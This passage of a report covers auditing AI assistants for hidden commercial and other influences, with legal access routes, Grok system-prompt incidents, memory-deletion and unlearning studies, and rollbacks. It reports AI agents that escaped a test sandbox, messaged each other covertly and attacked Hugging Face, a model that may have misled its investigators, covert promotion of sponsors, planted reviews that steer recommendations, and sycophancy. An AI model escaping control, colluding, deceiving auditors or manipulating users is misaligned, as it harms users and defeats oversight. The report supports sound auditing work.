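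A lie detector would also miss much of what matters in commercial influence. In the flight-booking experiments by Wu and colleagues, the assistants promoted the sponsored flight without any detected false statement about prices or durations. None of the three tasks involves identifying which source changed an answer. Goyal and colleagues varied access only as far as the model's hidden layers, and left logs, internal documents and training data to later work. The log of one conversation may be what a mattress buyer needs most, but it would not reveal an aim learned in training. In the auditing game with the concealed objective, only the team limited to the API failed.

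*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that access also involves information and time. Two outside organisations had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Outside researchers can face such limits even when they work inside the company. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They were not allowed to query the main model involved, so they couldn't run even a black-box test on it.

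## Who can demand access

OpenAI could set the terms of the Hugging Face investigation because it had chosen to give the researchers access. Most auditing that goes beyond the public product also happens with the company's permission and on its terms. The main exceptions come from law, especially in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates large online services.

| Who is asking | What they can obtain | Who decides |
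|---|---|---|
| A user | Their own answers and, in the EU, a copy of their personal data | The user, by legal right |
| An academic without special status | Answers from the public product or the API | The company, through its terms of service |
| An academic with vetted status in the EU | Internal data for research on certain risks, from January 2027 for ChatGPT | A national regulator, after hearing the company's objections |
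| A hired auditor | Whatever the contract allows, or all relevant data in a DSA audit | The company, within any legal minimum |
| A regulator | Documents, explanations and access to systems | The regulator, within its legal powers |

### What users can ask for

A user can ask the same question 40 times in their own account without anyone's permission. Using software to ask it thousands of times is riskier, because a company whose terms forbid this can close the account.

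The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. They can then donate that copy to researchers. The right covers only data about the person, so it doesn't extend to the system prompt, the ranking of web pages or the training data as a whole.

A standard export may also leave out data that would help trace an influence, such as a record of which memories the software added to a particular question. Such a record is arguably personal data, so a user could ask for it specifically, but the company may not have kept it. The regulation also gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly serious effects, such as a refused loan. A mattress recommendation would almost certainly not qualify.

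### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026, the EU classified ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* says ChatGPT is the first AI assistant to receive the designation and predicts that others with web search will follow.

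It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the new duties apply to its search function, which had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, and that many conversations never involve a search. A mattress question is therefore covered if it triggers a web search, but may not be if ChatGPT answers from training and memory. The DSA also requires OpenAI to assess risks from "related systems", which Vermeulen and Lemoine argue could include the chat function.

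Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data. Under Article 40(4), they can request internal data to study systemic risks, which include harm to elections, public health, media pluralism and consumer protection. A national regulator, which for OpenAI is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, checks among other things that the researchers are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. OpenAI can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it has to propose another way to provide the data.

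Researchers could use this route to answer questions that outside testing cannot, such as how often ChatGPT uses health memories when people ask about products. A study of whether ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers would plausibly qualify as research on consumer protection. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. But a buyer who only wants to know what influenced their own mattress recommendation can't use this route.

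Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers, including those at nonprofits, access to a service's publicly accessible data. On a social network, that includes millions of public posts. ChatGPT shows each answer only to the person who asked, so this right may give researchers very little unless regulators interpret it as permission to collect answers automatically.

Article 37 of the DSA requires an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but it must provide all relevant data, admit the auditor to its premises and answer questions. This is much more access than outside researchers usually get. The auditor checks whether OpenAI has met its duties under the DSA, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. Article 37 doesn't specifically require a paired test, though a good auditor might criticise a risk assessment that assumed advertisements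 don't affect answers. The first companies under these rules published their audits about 15 months after their duties began. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would appear around April 2028.

Two other duties could help outsiders sooner. One requires OpenAI to publish an archive of its advertisements, including when they ran. A tester could use it to compare the assistant's answers about mattresses before, during and after a mattress company's campaign, without the company's help. This would be weaker evidence than switching the campaign on and off at random, because companies often advertise during a sale or just after good reviews, which could also change the answers.

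The second duty concerns recommender systems, which select or rank what a user sees. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that services using them must offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. If regulators apply this rule to ChatGPT's product suggestions, users could compare answers with and without profiling in the same account.

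The Commission is in the strongest position to demand access. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and, where applicable, related systems. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the rules.

### The ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation by AI since February 2025. Article 5 covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that meet all of these conditions:

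- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Under the Act's preamble, ordinary lawful advertising does not in itself break this ban. An assistant that favours one of two equally good mattresses in return for a hidden payment is therefore unlikely to break it, though it may break consumer-protection law. An assistant that persuades a poor customer to buy a flight at twice the price more plausibly breaks the ban, but it is unclear whether the extra cost would count as significant harm.

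Srivastav and colleagues doubt that such bans are enforceable because of detection errors. Those errors are a strong objection to enforcing this ban by scanning answers for manipulation. They matter less when a regulator can obtain internal documents, because a system prompt telling the assistant to push a sponsor's product and conceal its intent would be good evidence of purpose. The regulator would still need a reason to look, such as a complaint from an employee or an unusual pattern in the answers.

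Article 5 refers to groups as well as individuals, which may make the condition about people's decisions easier to meet. A regulator could arguably rely on an experiment like the one with sponsored books, which showed an effect on a group but not on particular people.

A detector can also use a much broader definition of manipulation than the law does. Srivastav and colleagues wrote five prompts for each of their ten categories of steering and tried them on three models per category. In every category, each model tested gave at least one answer that fitted. Grok 3, for example, mocked a user who had ordered a family-size pizza, which the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. The answer was unkind, but it is hard to see what harmful decision it caused. Even a detector that caught every such answer would leave most of the legal questions unanswered.

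### Audits in the United States

The American arrangements mostly target severe dangers. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also agreed to announce by then how they will introduce internal controls, including ones to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027.

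These commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could interpret "model safety" broadly enough to include covert steering of users, but the published commitments don't require this. They also don't give outside researchers any right to see the results.

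The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require audits of developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Each would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it followed the framework. The largest developers would also have to deal with assessors licensed by the Commerce Department.

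The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct by the model, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or evading control. If an assistant steered 11 million people into paying $100 too much for a mattress, they would lose $1.1 billion in total. This would almost certainly not count, because the loss would be spread over millions of separate purchases, so auditors would have no reason to cover it.

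LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill's sponsors introduced it on 23 July and that the House referred it to two committees. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

California already requires developers to report certain "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues note that the definition was too narrow to cover the Hugging Face attack. The law is therefore very unlikely to require reports of biased shopping advice.

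Ordinary consumer-protection law is more relevant. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from a company it suspects of deceiving customers, for example by falsely promising that advertisements don't influence its assistant's answers. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan proposes requiring assistants to disclose the sources they relied on, and publishing the share of answers that include attributed sources. This would cover everyday answers, but a high share wouldn't show that the assistants had based their answers on the sources they cited.

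### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much the terms of access can affect the findings. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another during a test of their hacking skills, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate.

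METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven agreed questions. They covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether the models had concealed their actions or worked together. The last question, which OpenAI had requested, was whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour.

The agreement did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or how OpenAI could correct it. The researchers could therefore establish only what the agents did. An auditor working on similar terms might show that an assistant favours a sponsor but be unable to investigate why.

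OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided about 1,300 transcripts in total. On the third visit, the researchers learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent. If the investigation had ended as planned, their account would probably have included that mistake.

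Six days was also too short for three people to read the transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident, do most of the reading. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

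OpenAI could redact the report, but the researchers kept the right to describe the general terms. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, while their private report to the company had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cuts marked in the text, but readers cannot check this.

The researchers also faced pressure unrelated to redaction. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Any investigator who relies on a company's goodwill to be invited back will have the same worry, and a legal right of access would largely remove it.

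Despite these restrictions, OpenAI shared more data when asked, made nine of its researchers available for questions and greatly increased the computing power the outside team could use. The team couldn't query the main model involved, but OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack.

### Reasons for refusing access, and possible compromises

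Companies have some good reasons to limit access. A careless disclosure of training methods or model weights could help a competitor. Goyal and colleagues note that even API access can be enough to extract training data or to train a rival model on the answers. An honest auditor who collects 16,800 answers to test for an advertiser's influence may therefore look much like someone trying to copy the model.

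Privacy is the best argument for withholding conversation logs, since people tell assistants about their health, money and relationships, but it is a poor argument for withholding a system prompt, which is normally the same for many users. Cybernews' *Google challenges EU search data order for AI rivals* reports on a related dispute, in which Google cites privacy in contesting an order to share search data with competitors, while the European Commission says that anonymisation will protect users. Google's argument would be weaker against an auditor who examined the data on Google's premises and could not take it away.

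*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes on-site access of this kind as one of its compromises. A few members of the audit team would see the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. Today, companies usually negotiate such access in private contracts and can influence the audit's timing and scope and the publication of its results. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to choose whichever auditor asks for the least access.

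Under the same proposal's staged disclosure, the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, and the public would get a shorter or redacted version. The FRONTIER Act is similar and, according to PolicyRisk, would require developers to publish a summary and a redacted audit report within 30 days. Staged disclosure works well for measuring influence because the most useful result is often a single number. An auditor could report that advertising raised an advertiser's share of recommendations by two percentage points, with the margin of error, without revealing any conversations or model weights. The public version should also list the questions the company refused to let the auditor investigate, or readers may assume that the auditor looked and found nothing.

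*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours for researchers who work without internal access. These are promises or laws that protect people who test systems in good faith and follow accepted practices. A safe harbour could allow a university team to create sock puppets and send automated questions without risking a lawsuit or losing its accounts, but it would not give the team any internal data.

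## Removing a source that has been identified

An auditor who discovers why an assistant favours a mattress brand can rarely fix the problem directly. If the cause is the system prompt, the operator can rewrite it in minutes. If it is a stored memory, the user can delete it just as quickly but may miss copies. If the model learned the preference in training, only the developer can undo it, and that can take months.

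### System prompts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to correct the system prompt of its assistant Grok several times in 2025. In February, users noticed a new line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI removed the line once people had pointed it out, and that an xAI engineer blamed a new employee. Users could catch this one because Grok's prompts were open to them.

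On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok then began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, such as why business software is hard to replace. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said the unauthorized change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's review process. xAI reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company also promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. xAI did not name the person responsible or give the exact wording of the change.

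Less than two months later, on 7 July, an update elsewhere in xAI's code brought a set of old instructions back into use, and the next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). To find the cause, xAI experimented with removing parts of the instructions, much as ContextCite does with retrieved text, and it blamed three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. In a thread full of extremist posts, these lines led Grok to echo the posts.

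A reviewer could easily have approved the second and third lines, since nothing in their wording suggests antisemitism. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders read its instructions, but they may have to test an instruction to find out what it does.

The prompts xAI published were also incomplete. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* pointed out that the line about political correctness never appeared in the published history, and that xAI updated this history by hand. The history did show that on 9 July xAI deleted a different line, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) documents this deletion and the addition of a similar line three days later. An outsider relying on the published history could therefore have blamed the wrong instruction.

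Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders spot a suspicious instruction and see when the text changed. They can also test a line's effect by running the prompt through the API with and without it. But they can't confirm that the product uses the published text or that the text is complete. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared five prompts that Anthropic had published for its Claude models with leaked versions. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, with most of the extra text about tools and procedures. Nobody has verified the leaked texts, but if they are roughly accurate, the official prompts contain only a small part of the instructions.

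Most companies publish less. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), OpenAI and Google disclosed no system prompts for their leading systems as of July 2025. Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the prompts of its chat products, apparently not counting xAI.

An outsider can try to infer from an assistant's answers whether it uses a particular prompt. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) describes a method that uses 25 questions to detect copied prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.876 when both systems used the same model. But on one task, adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone lowered the score from 0.978 to 0.547. A company could defeat the check without removing the instruction the auditor was looking for.

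### Memories and their copies

A user who wants ChatGPT to forget that they have back pain has to find every place that mentions it. OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and then to remove it from the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), uploaded files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but doesn't delete the original. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

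Asking the assistant to forget something may not work either. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from three products. ChatGPT mentioned a fact that the user had asked it to forget. Copilot said it would not retain a fact and removed it from its saved memories, but the fact stayed in the chat history and came up again. A Gemini user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but other replies still revealed that the user lived there.

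Ohrimenko's solution is to record which earlier messages the model had in its input when it wrote each answer. Deleting a message also deletes every answer the model wrote with that message in its input, then every later answer it wrote with one of those answers in its input, and so on. In the experiment, GPT-4.1 nano was told a set of facts, asked to delete some, and then asked about the deleted ones.

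| System | Personal facts: correct before → after deletion | Invented authors: correct before → after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1% → 1% | 32.5% → 32.5% |
| Ordinary memory | 100% → 96% | 75% → 70% |
| Memory that tracks dependencies | 100% → 2.5% | 95% → 27.5% |

After the deletion, the score on the invented authors was 27.5%. The model without memory scored 32.5% without ever learning the facts, so the deletion worked as far as this test could detect. GPT-5 nano with ordinary memory answered more questions about the deleted facts correctly after the deletion request than before it. Ohrimenko suggests this may be because a request to forget a fact also repeats it.

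Summaries can keep a deleted fact available even when no one mentions it again. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave assistants a secret code, summarised the conversation and deleted the original message. Matched assistants went through the same steps without receiving the code. When asked a single question, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, revealed the code in about two thirds of cases, while the matched assistants never did. When the researchers deleted the affected summaries and rebuilt them from the remaining messages, the model never revealed the code. The summaries were word-for-word copies of the messages, so the two-thirds rate doesn't apply to commercial assistants, whose summaries leave things out.

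*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) also reports that deleting only the original record made no detectable difference to what the summary revealed. Rewriting the summary, deleting it, and replacing the relevant part with a redaction notice each worked.

An assistant may also keep a conclusion it drew from the deleted fact. Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52% of the ChatGPT memories they studied, such as a note that someone feared failure when making major career decisions. If the user deletes the chat about a rejected job application, a note like this may remain, and a search for "job application" would not find it.

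A fact is hardest to remove when no remaining record states it but several together imply it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long invented conversations. In one conversation, a user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. Other messages separately mention the contract, the firm's owner, her marriage and her husband's job. After the researchers deleted the message that stated each secret, models given the remaining evidence could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets, depending on the model and the memory design.

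Deleting ten more messages, chosen by a language model, reduced this to between 39% and 76%. On average, three well-chosen deletions would have been enough to make a secret impossible to derive. But the 20 messages the model could choose from contained only about half the evidence, because the search had selected messages that resembled the deletion request.

The *MemCut* results also show that asking an assistant about a secret can be a misleading way to check whether it has been deleted. In the memory design that stores each message unchanged, the assistants answered 8% to 11% of the questions about the secrets after these deletions when they relied on their own search, but 41% to 46% when the researchers gave them the surviving evidence. A user who asked about the secret would usually conclude that the assistant had forgotten it, although a differently worded question might still retrieve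 it. The researchers deliberately supported each secret with about eight messages, so these rates don't show how often ordinary facts survive deletion.

To check whether a deletion worked, a ChatGPT user can again compare answers from personalized and unpersonalized temporary chats. The chats should be temporary because asking about back pain in an ordinary one would create another record of it. OpenAI says deletions may not take effect immediately, so it is worth repeating the test a few days later.

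### Blocking and down-ranking web pages

If a planted review led ChatGPT to recommend brand B, the operator can block the page or the whole website from search results. If the site is unreliable but sometimes useful, the operator can lower the page's rank instead. Both changes can take effect at the next search, unless the software has stored old results. The user has less control, but can turn search off where the product allows it, or tell the assistant to ignore the site, though it may not comply.

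Down-ranking a source may have little effect when the model's input includes many pages. In API tests by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, a search returned about 37 pages. With that many, a review moved from third place to thirtieth would often remain in the input.

Copies can defeat both measures. Suppose 20 other sites have copied the review, and a search has a 10% chance of returning each one. If those chances are independent, then even after the operator blocks the original, the probability that at least one copy reaches the model is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Propaganda networks publish the same claims on many sites, and press releases spread in much the same way.

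The operator can instead block pages by their content, for example by measuring how many five-word sequences two pages share. This catches exact copies but not paraphrases or translations. Patsakis and colleagues used this kind of measure on system prompts and found pairs from different companies that were very similar in meaning but shared almost no wording. Software that compares meaning would catch more rewritten copies, but it would also block honest reviewers who independently reached the same conclusion.

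xAI tried another approach after Grok's July failure. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, where it found the "MechaHitler" meme, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025). Blocking every page that repeated the meme would have been hopeless. Instead, xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them, and later added "even when asked" (Willison, 2025). This works however many copies exist, but it depends on the model following the instruction, and it covers only questions about Grok itself.

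To check that a block works, the operator should search the returned pages for the claim as well as the blocked address. Outsiders can do this only through the API.

### Retraining, further training and unlearning

If brand B's advantage comes from training data, the most thorough remedy is to remove that data and retrain the model from scratch. For a large model, this takes weeks or months and a lot of computing power. It also works only if the developer finds all the relevant data, which the tracing experiments suggest is difficult.

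Removing the right data can have a lasting effect. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on data without documents about dangerous biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. But they could still use that information when it appeared in the prompt, so a model retrained without reviews of brand B could favour the brand again if a web search returned those reviews.

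Further training is much cheaper. The developer shows the model examples of balanced mattress advice and adjusts it to produce more answers like them. This may take only days, but it can leave the old preference in the weights, where an unusual question or later training may bring it out.

Unlearning tries to approximate the result of retraining by adjusting the existing model. One method, negative preference optimization, dates from 2024 and works as follows:

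1. The developer collects a forget set, such as answers that promote brand B, and a retain set of ordinary answers that the model should still be able to give.
2. It keeps an unchanged copy of the original model for comparison.
3. For each answer in the forget set, it calculates r, the probability the current model gives to that answer divided by the probability the original model gives it. At the start, r = 1.
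4. It adjusts the weights to reduce

   loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β) + λ × (loss on the retain set),

   with the first term averaged over the forget set. The setting β controls how quickly the method eases off, and λ controls how strongly it protects the ordinary answers.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the unwanted answers are sufficiently unlikely, and then tests the model.

An older method pushes the probability of the unwanted answers down without limit, which can ruin the model's other abilities. Here the push weakens as an unwanted answer becomes less likely. Its strength is 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. With β = 1, the strength starts at 1 and drops to about 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely than it was originally.

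A model that no longer praises brand B may have lost the preference or may only have stopped expressing it. To find out, testers try to bring the behaviour back, starting with rephrased questions. In a stronger test, they retrain the model on some of the facts it was trained to forget, then ask about others that those facts don't reveal. When Deeb and Roger did this in 2024, the models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. The retraining didn't supply the facts being tested, so they must still have been in the weights.

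Routine compression can undo unlearning. Operators often compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) found that models that had kept their general abilities after unlearning retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% after rounding to four bits. Unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding largely erased the change. A developer should test the compressed version if that is the one people will use.

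Most of this evidence concerns facts, and a commercial preference may be harder to define and remove. Kane and colleagues' limited training method is one possible test of removal, since a preference that returns unusually easily was probably never removed.

The same information may also be in both the model's weights and the assistant's memory. If a developer removes it only from the weights, a stored conversation may still produce the same answer. Saleh and colleagues describe a 2026 method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, that suppresses the information in both places.

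### Repeating the test after a fix

The final check is to repeat the original paired test, preferably comparing the corrected assistant with one that never had the source. Finding no significant difference is not enough to show that the influence is gone, because a small test can miss what remains. Suppose the assistant recommended brand B 60% of the time with the source and 30% without it, and after the fix both assistants recommend it 30% of the time. With 40 answers from each, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points, so two thirds of the original influence could remain. With 400 answers from each, the margin is about 6 points.

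The tester should add new questions, because a fix may work only on the ones that exposed the problem. If an operator has told the assistant not to promote brand B when people ask about mattresses, the tester could ask about beds, back pain and wedding presents to see whether the assistant still favours brand B. The tester should also check the scoring method. Saleh and colleagues found that some models revealed the deleted code in a format the scoring software did not recognise, so the software recorded that the code had not come back.

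It can be hard to tell whether the fix or an unannounced update caused an improvement. Before reporting the problem, outsiders should save the original answers with their dates and version names. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* lists these among the evidence outsiders can preserve. The model's developer can compare the weights before and after the fix, and a business that built its assistant on another company's model can replay the incident using its own logs and prompts.

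The same influence may also return by another route. Grok's "MechaHitler" answers began with instructions in its prompt. After xAI removed those instructions, the name came back through web searches. Similarly, if an operator deletes a secret instruction to promote brand B, users' saved chats may still contain the assistant's earlier praise for the brand. A tester can repeat the questions with memory and search both off, with each on alone, and with both on. If brand B's advantage appears only when memory is on, the tester can check the user's stored conversations next.

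## Correcting answers when the source cannot be found

Suppose ChatGPT recommends brand B's mattress 60% of the time, and OpenAI has checked the system prompt, memory and search results without finding out why. The preference may come from training, and attempts to trace a preference to its source there often fail. OpenAI could still correct the answers if it had a way to measure how often ChatGPT recommends brand B and a standard for how often it should. It could then make a change, test ChatGPT on new questions, and keep the change if the rate moved towards the standard and nothing else got worse.

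One practical reason to correct answers without finding the source is that every fix needs a test afterwards either way. This approach also covers influences that several changes produced together, which have no single source.

The standard is harder. Nobody can compare an answer with the one the assistant would give without the source if they don't know what to remove. An operator can still ask what users would endorse on reflection, or require that certain details make no difference. *Position* (2026) expresses the second idea as

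f(g(x)) = f(x) for every x,

where x is a question, g adds or changes an irrelevant detail such as the user's opinion, and f is the model's answer. For an assistant whose answers vary, both sides have to be distributions. An auditor can check this condition without knowing why the model reacts to the detail.

### Undoing recent changes

If a fault is new, the operator can restore the last version without it. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. The updated model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act impulsively.

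According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard tests showed no serious problem before launch, and the few users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured it. The company relied on the users' reactions and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

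The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and was finished before OpenAI had an explanation.

The explanation OpenAI published on 2 May was still tentative. The update had combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

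Suppose the main reward signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and each of three changes adds back 0.4 points. With one change, the flattering answer has a net penalty of 0.6 points, and with two, the penalty is 0.2. With all three, it has a net gain of 0.2. Removing any one of the changes would have prevented the problem, so no single change is the cause. Restoring the old version removes all three.

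Rolling back to an earlier version of the model also removes any improvements made since. The earlier version has its own faults, so a rollback can't fix a preference for brand B that has been present for several generations of models. A rollback also doesn't delete the faulty version's answers from users' chat histories, where the assistant's memory might later draw on them.

Outsiders can ask for a rollback only if they know something has changed. OpenAI did not announce this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes gave too little detail. It promised to explain even small updates, add tests for sycophancy, and block launches over personality problems even when A/B tests look good.

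### Switching off a layer

A ChatGPT user can't restore an old model but can turn off memory. This removes the influence of every remembered detail, so the user doesn't have to find the one that affected the answer.

Correcting for the influence of memories can make answers more accurate. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave a model questions with and without memories that were all true and relevant. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 77.3% when the memories were present. Of the answers that had been right without memory, 19.4% became wrong, and all of these followed the memory. The loss in everyday use is probably much smaller, because the questions came from tests designed to mislead assistants in this way. The sample may also have been small, since the percentages would fit as few as 25 questions from each of three tests.

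*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports an experiment on 14 models in which earlier conversation that revealed the user's persona made inappropriate agreement more common, while a long series of unrelated questions on maths, science and coding made it slightly less common. The increase therefore doesn't seem to come merely from giving the model more to read.

But memory is also useful. Ning and colleagues give the example of an assistant whose memory records that its user is a cardiologist. That should affect how technically the assistant explains a new guideline, but it shouldn't lead the assistant to recommend one treatment when a patient's test results favour another. Turning memory off removes the useful influence as well as the harmful one.

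Answering without memory may do little harm on average. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the answer that used their memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer that didn't in 41.9%, and they rated the rest about equal. A gap that small could be due to chance, but the results varied widely between models. People preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memory by 59.5% to 30.7%, while they preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory by 48.1% to 36.5%.

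The researchers picked questions where memory changed the answer substantially, so these figures don't describe typical requests. People's choices were also unstable. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and chose the same side only 68% of the time. Judging single answers also doesn't account for the inconvenience of having to explain a bad back again in every new chat.

An operator can sometimes repair the memory layer without knowing which memory misled the model in a particular answer. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found that memory systems raised sycophancy by up to 40% compared with leaving the earlier conversation in the model's input. They mainly blame the step that saves short snippets of what the user said, because it can keep a misconception and drop the assistant's correction. Saving the assistant's replies too, or saving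 a summary of the whole conversation, substantially reduced the problem.

Turning off search removes both planted and honest reviews. The assistant then relies on its training, so it may recommend a mattress that is no longer made, and it will keep any preference for brand B that it learned in training. ChatGPT users can remove advertisements by paying for a Plus subscription, but if OpenAI is right that advertisements don't affect the answers, this won't improve the advice. An operator that dropped advertising altogether would lose revenue that helps pay for free accounts.

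### Training a model to ignore a cue

A developer can also train the model to stop the behaviour. Unlearning requires a set of answers for the model to forget. Consistency training instead teaches the model to answer the same way whether or not an irrelevant cue is present.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried this on Google's Gemma and Gemini models. They took multiple-choice questions and made a second version of each, in which the user expressed a liking for a wrong answer. The model first answered the plain question. The researchers then trained it to give that same answer to the version with the cue, by reducing

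loss = −log P(answer to the plain question | question with the cue).

The method does not require anyone to write ideal answers, discover why the model gives in to users, or search for the training examples that made it susceptible. But someone does have to name the cue in the question that they suspect is influencing the answer.

After this training, Gemma 3 27B resisted the user's wrong suggestion 79.5% of the time, up from 67.8%, and its score on a test of general knowledge rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 86.0% to 89.2%, but its general knowledge score fell by about a point. A variant that matches the model's internal activations instead of its words worked about equally well against sycophancy.

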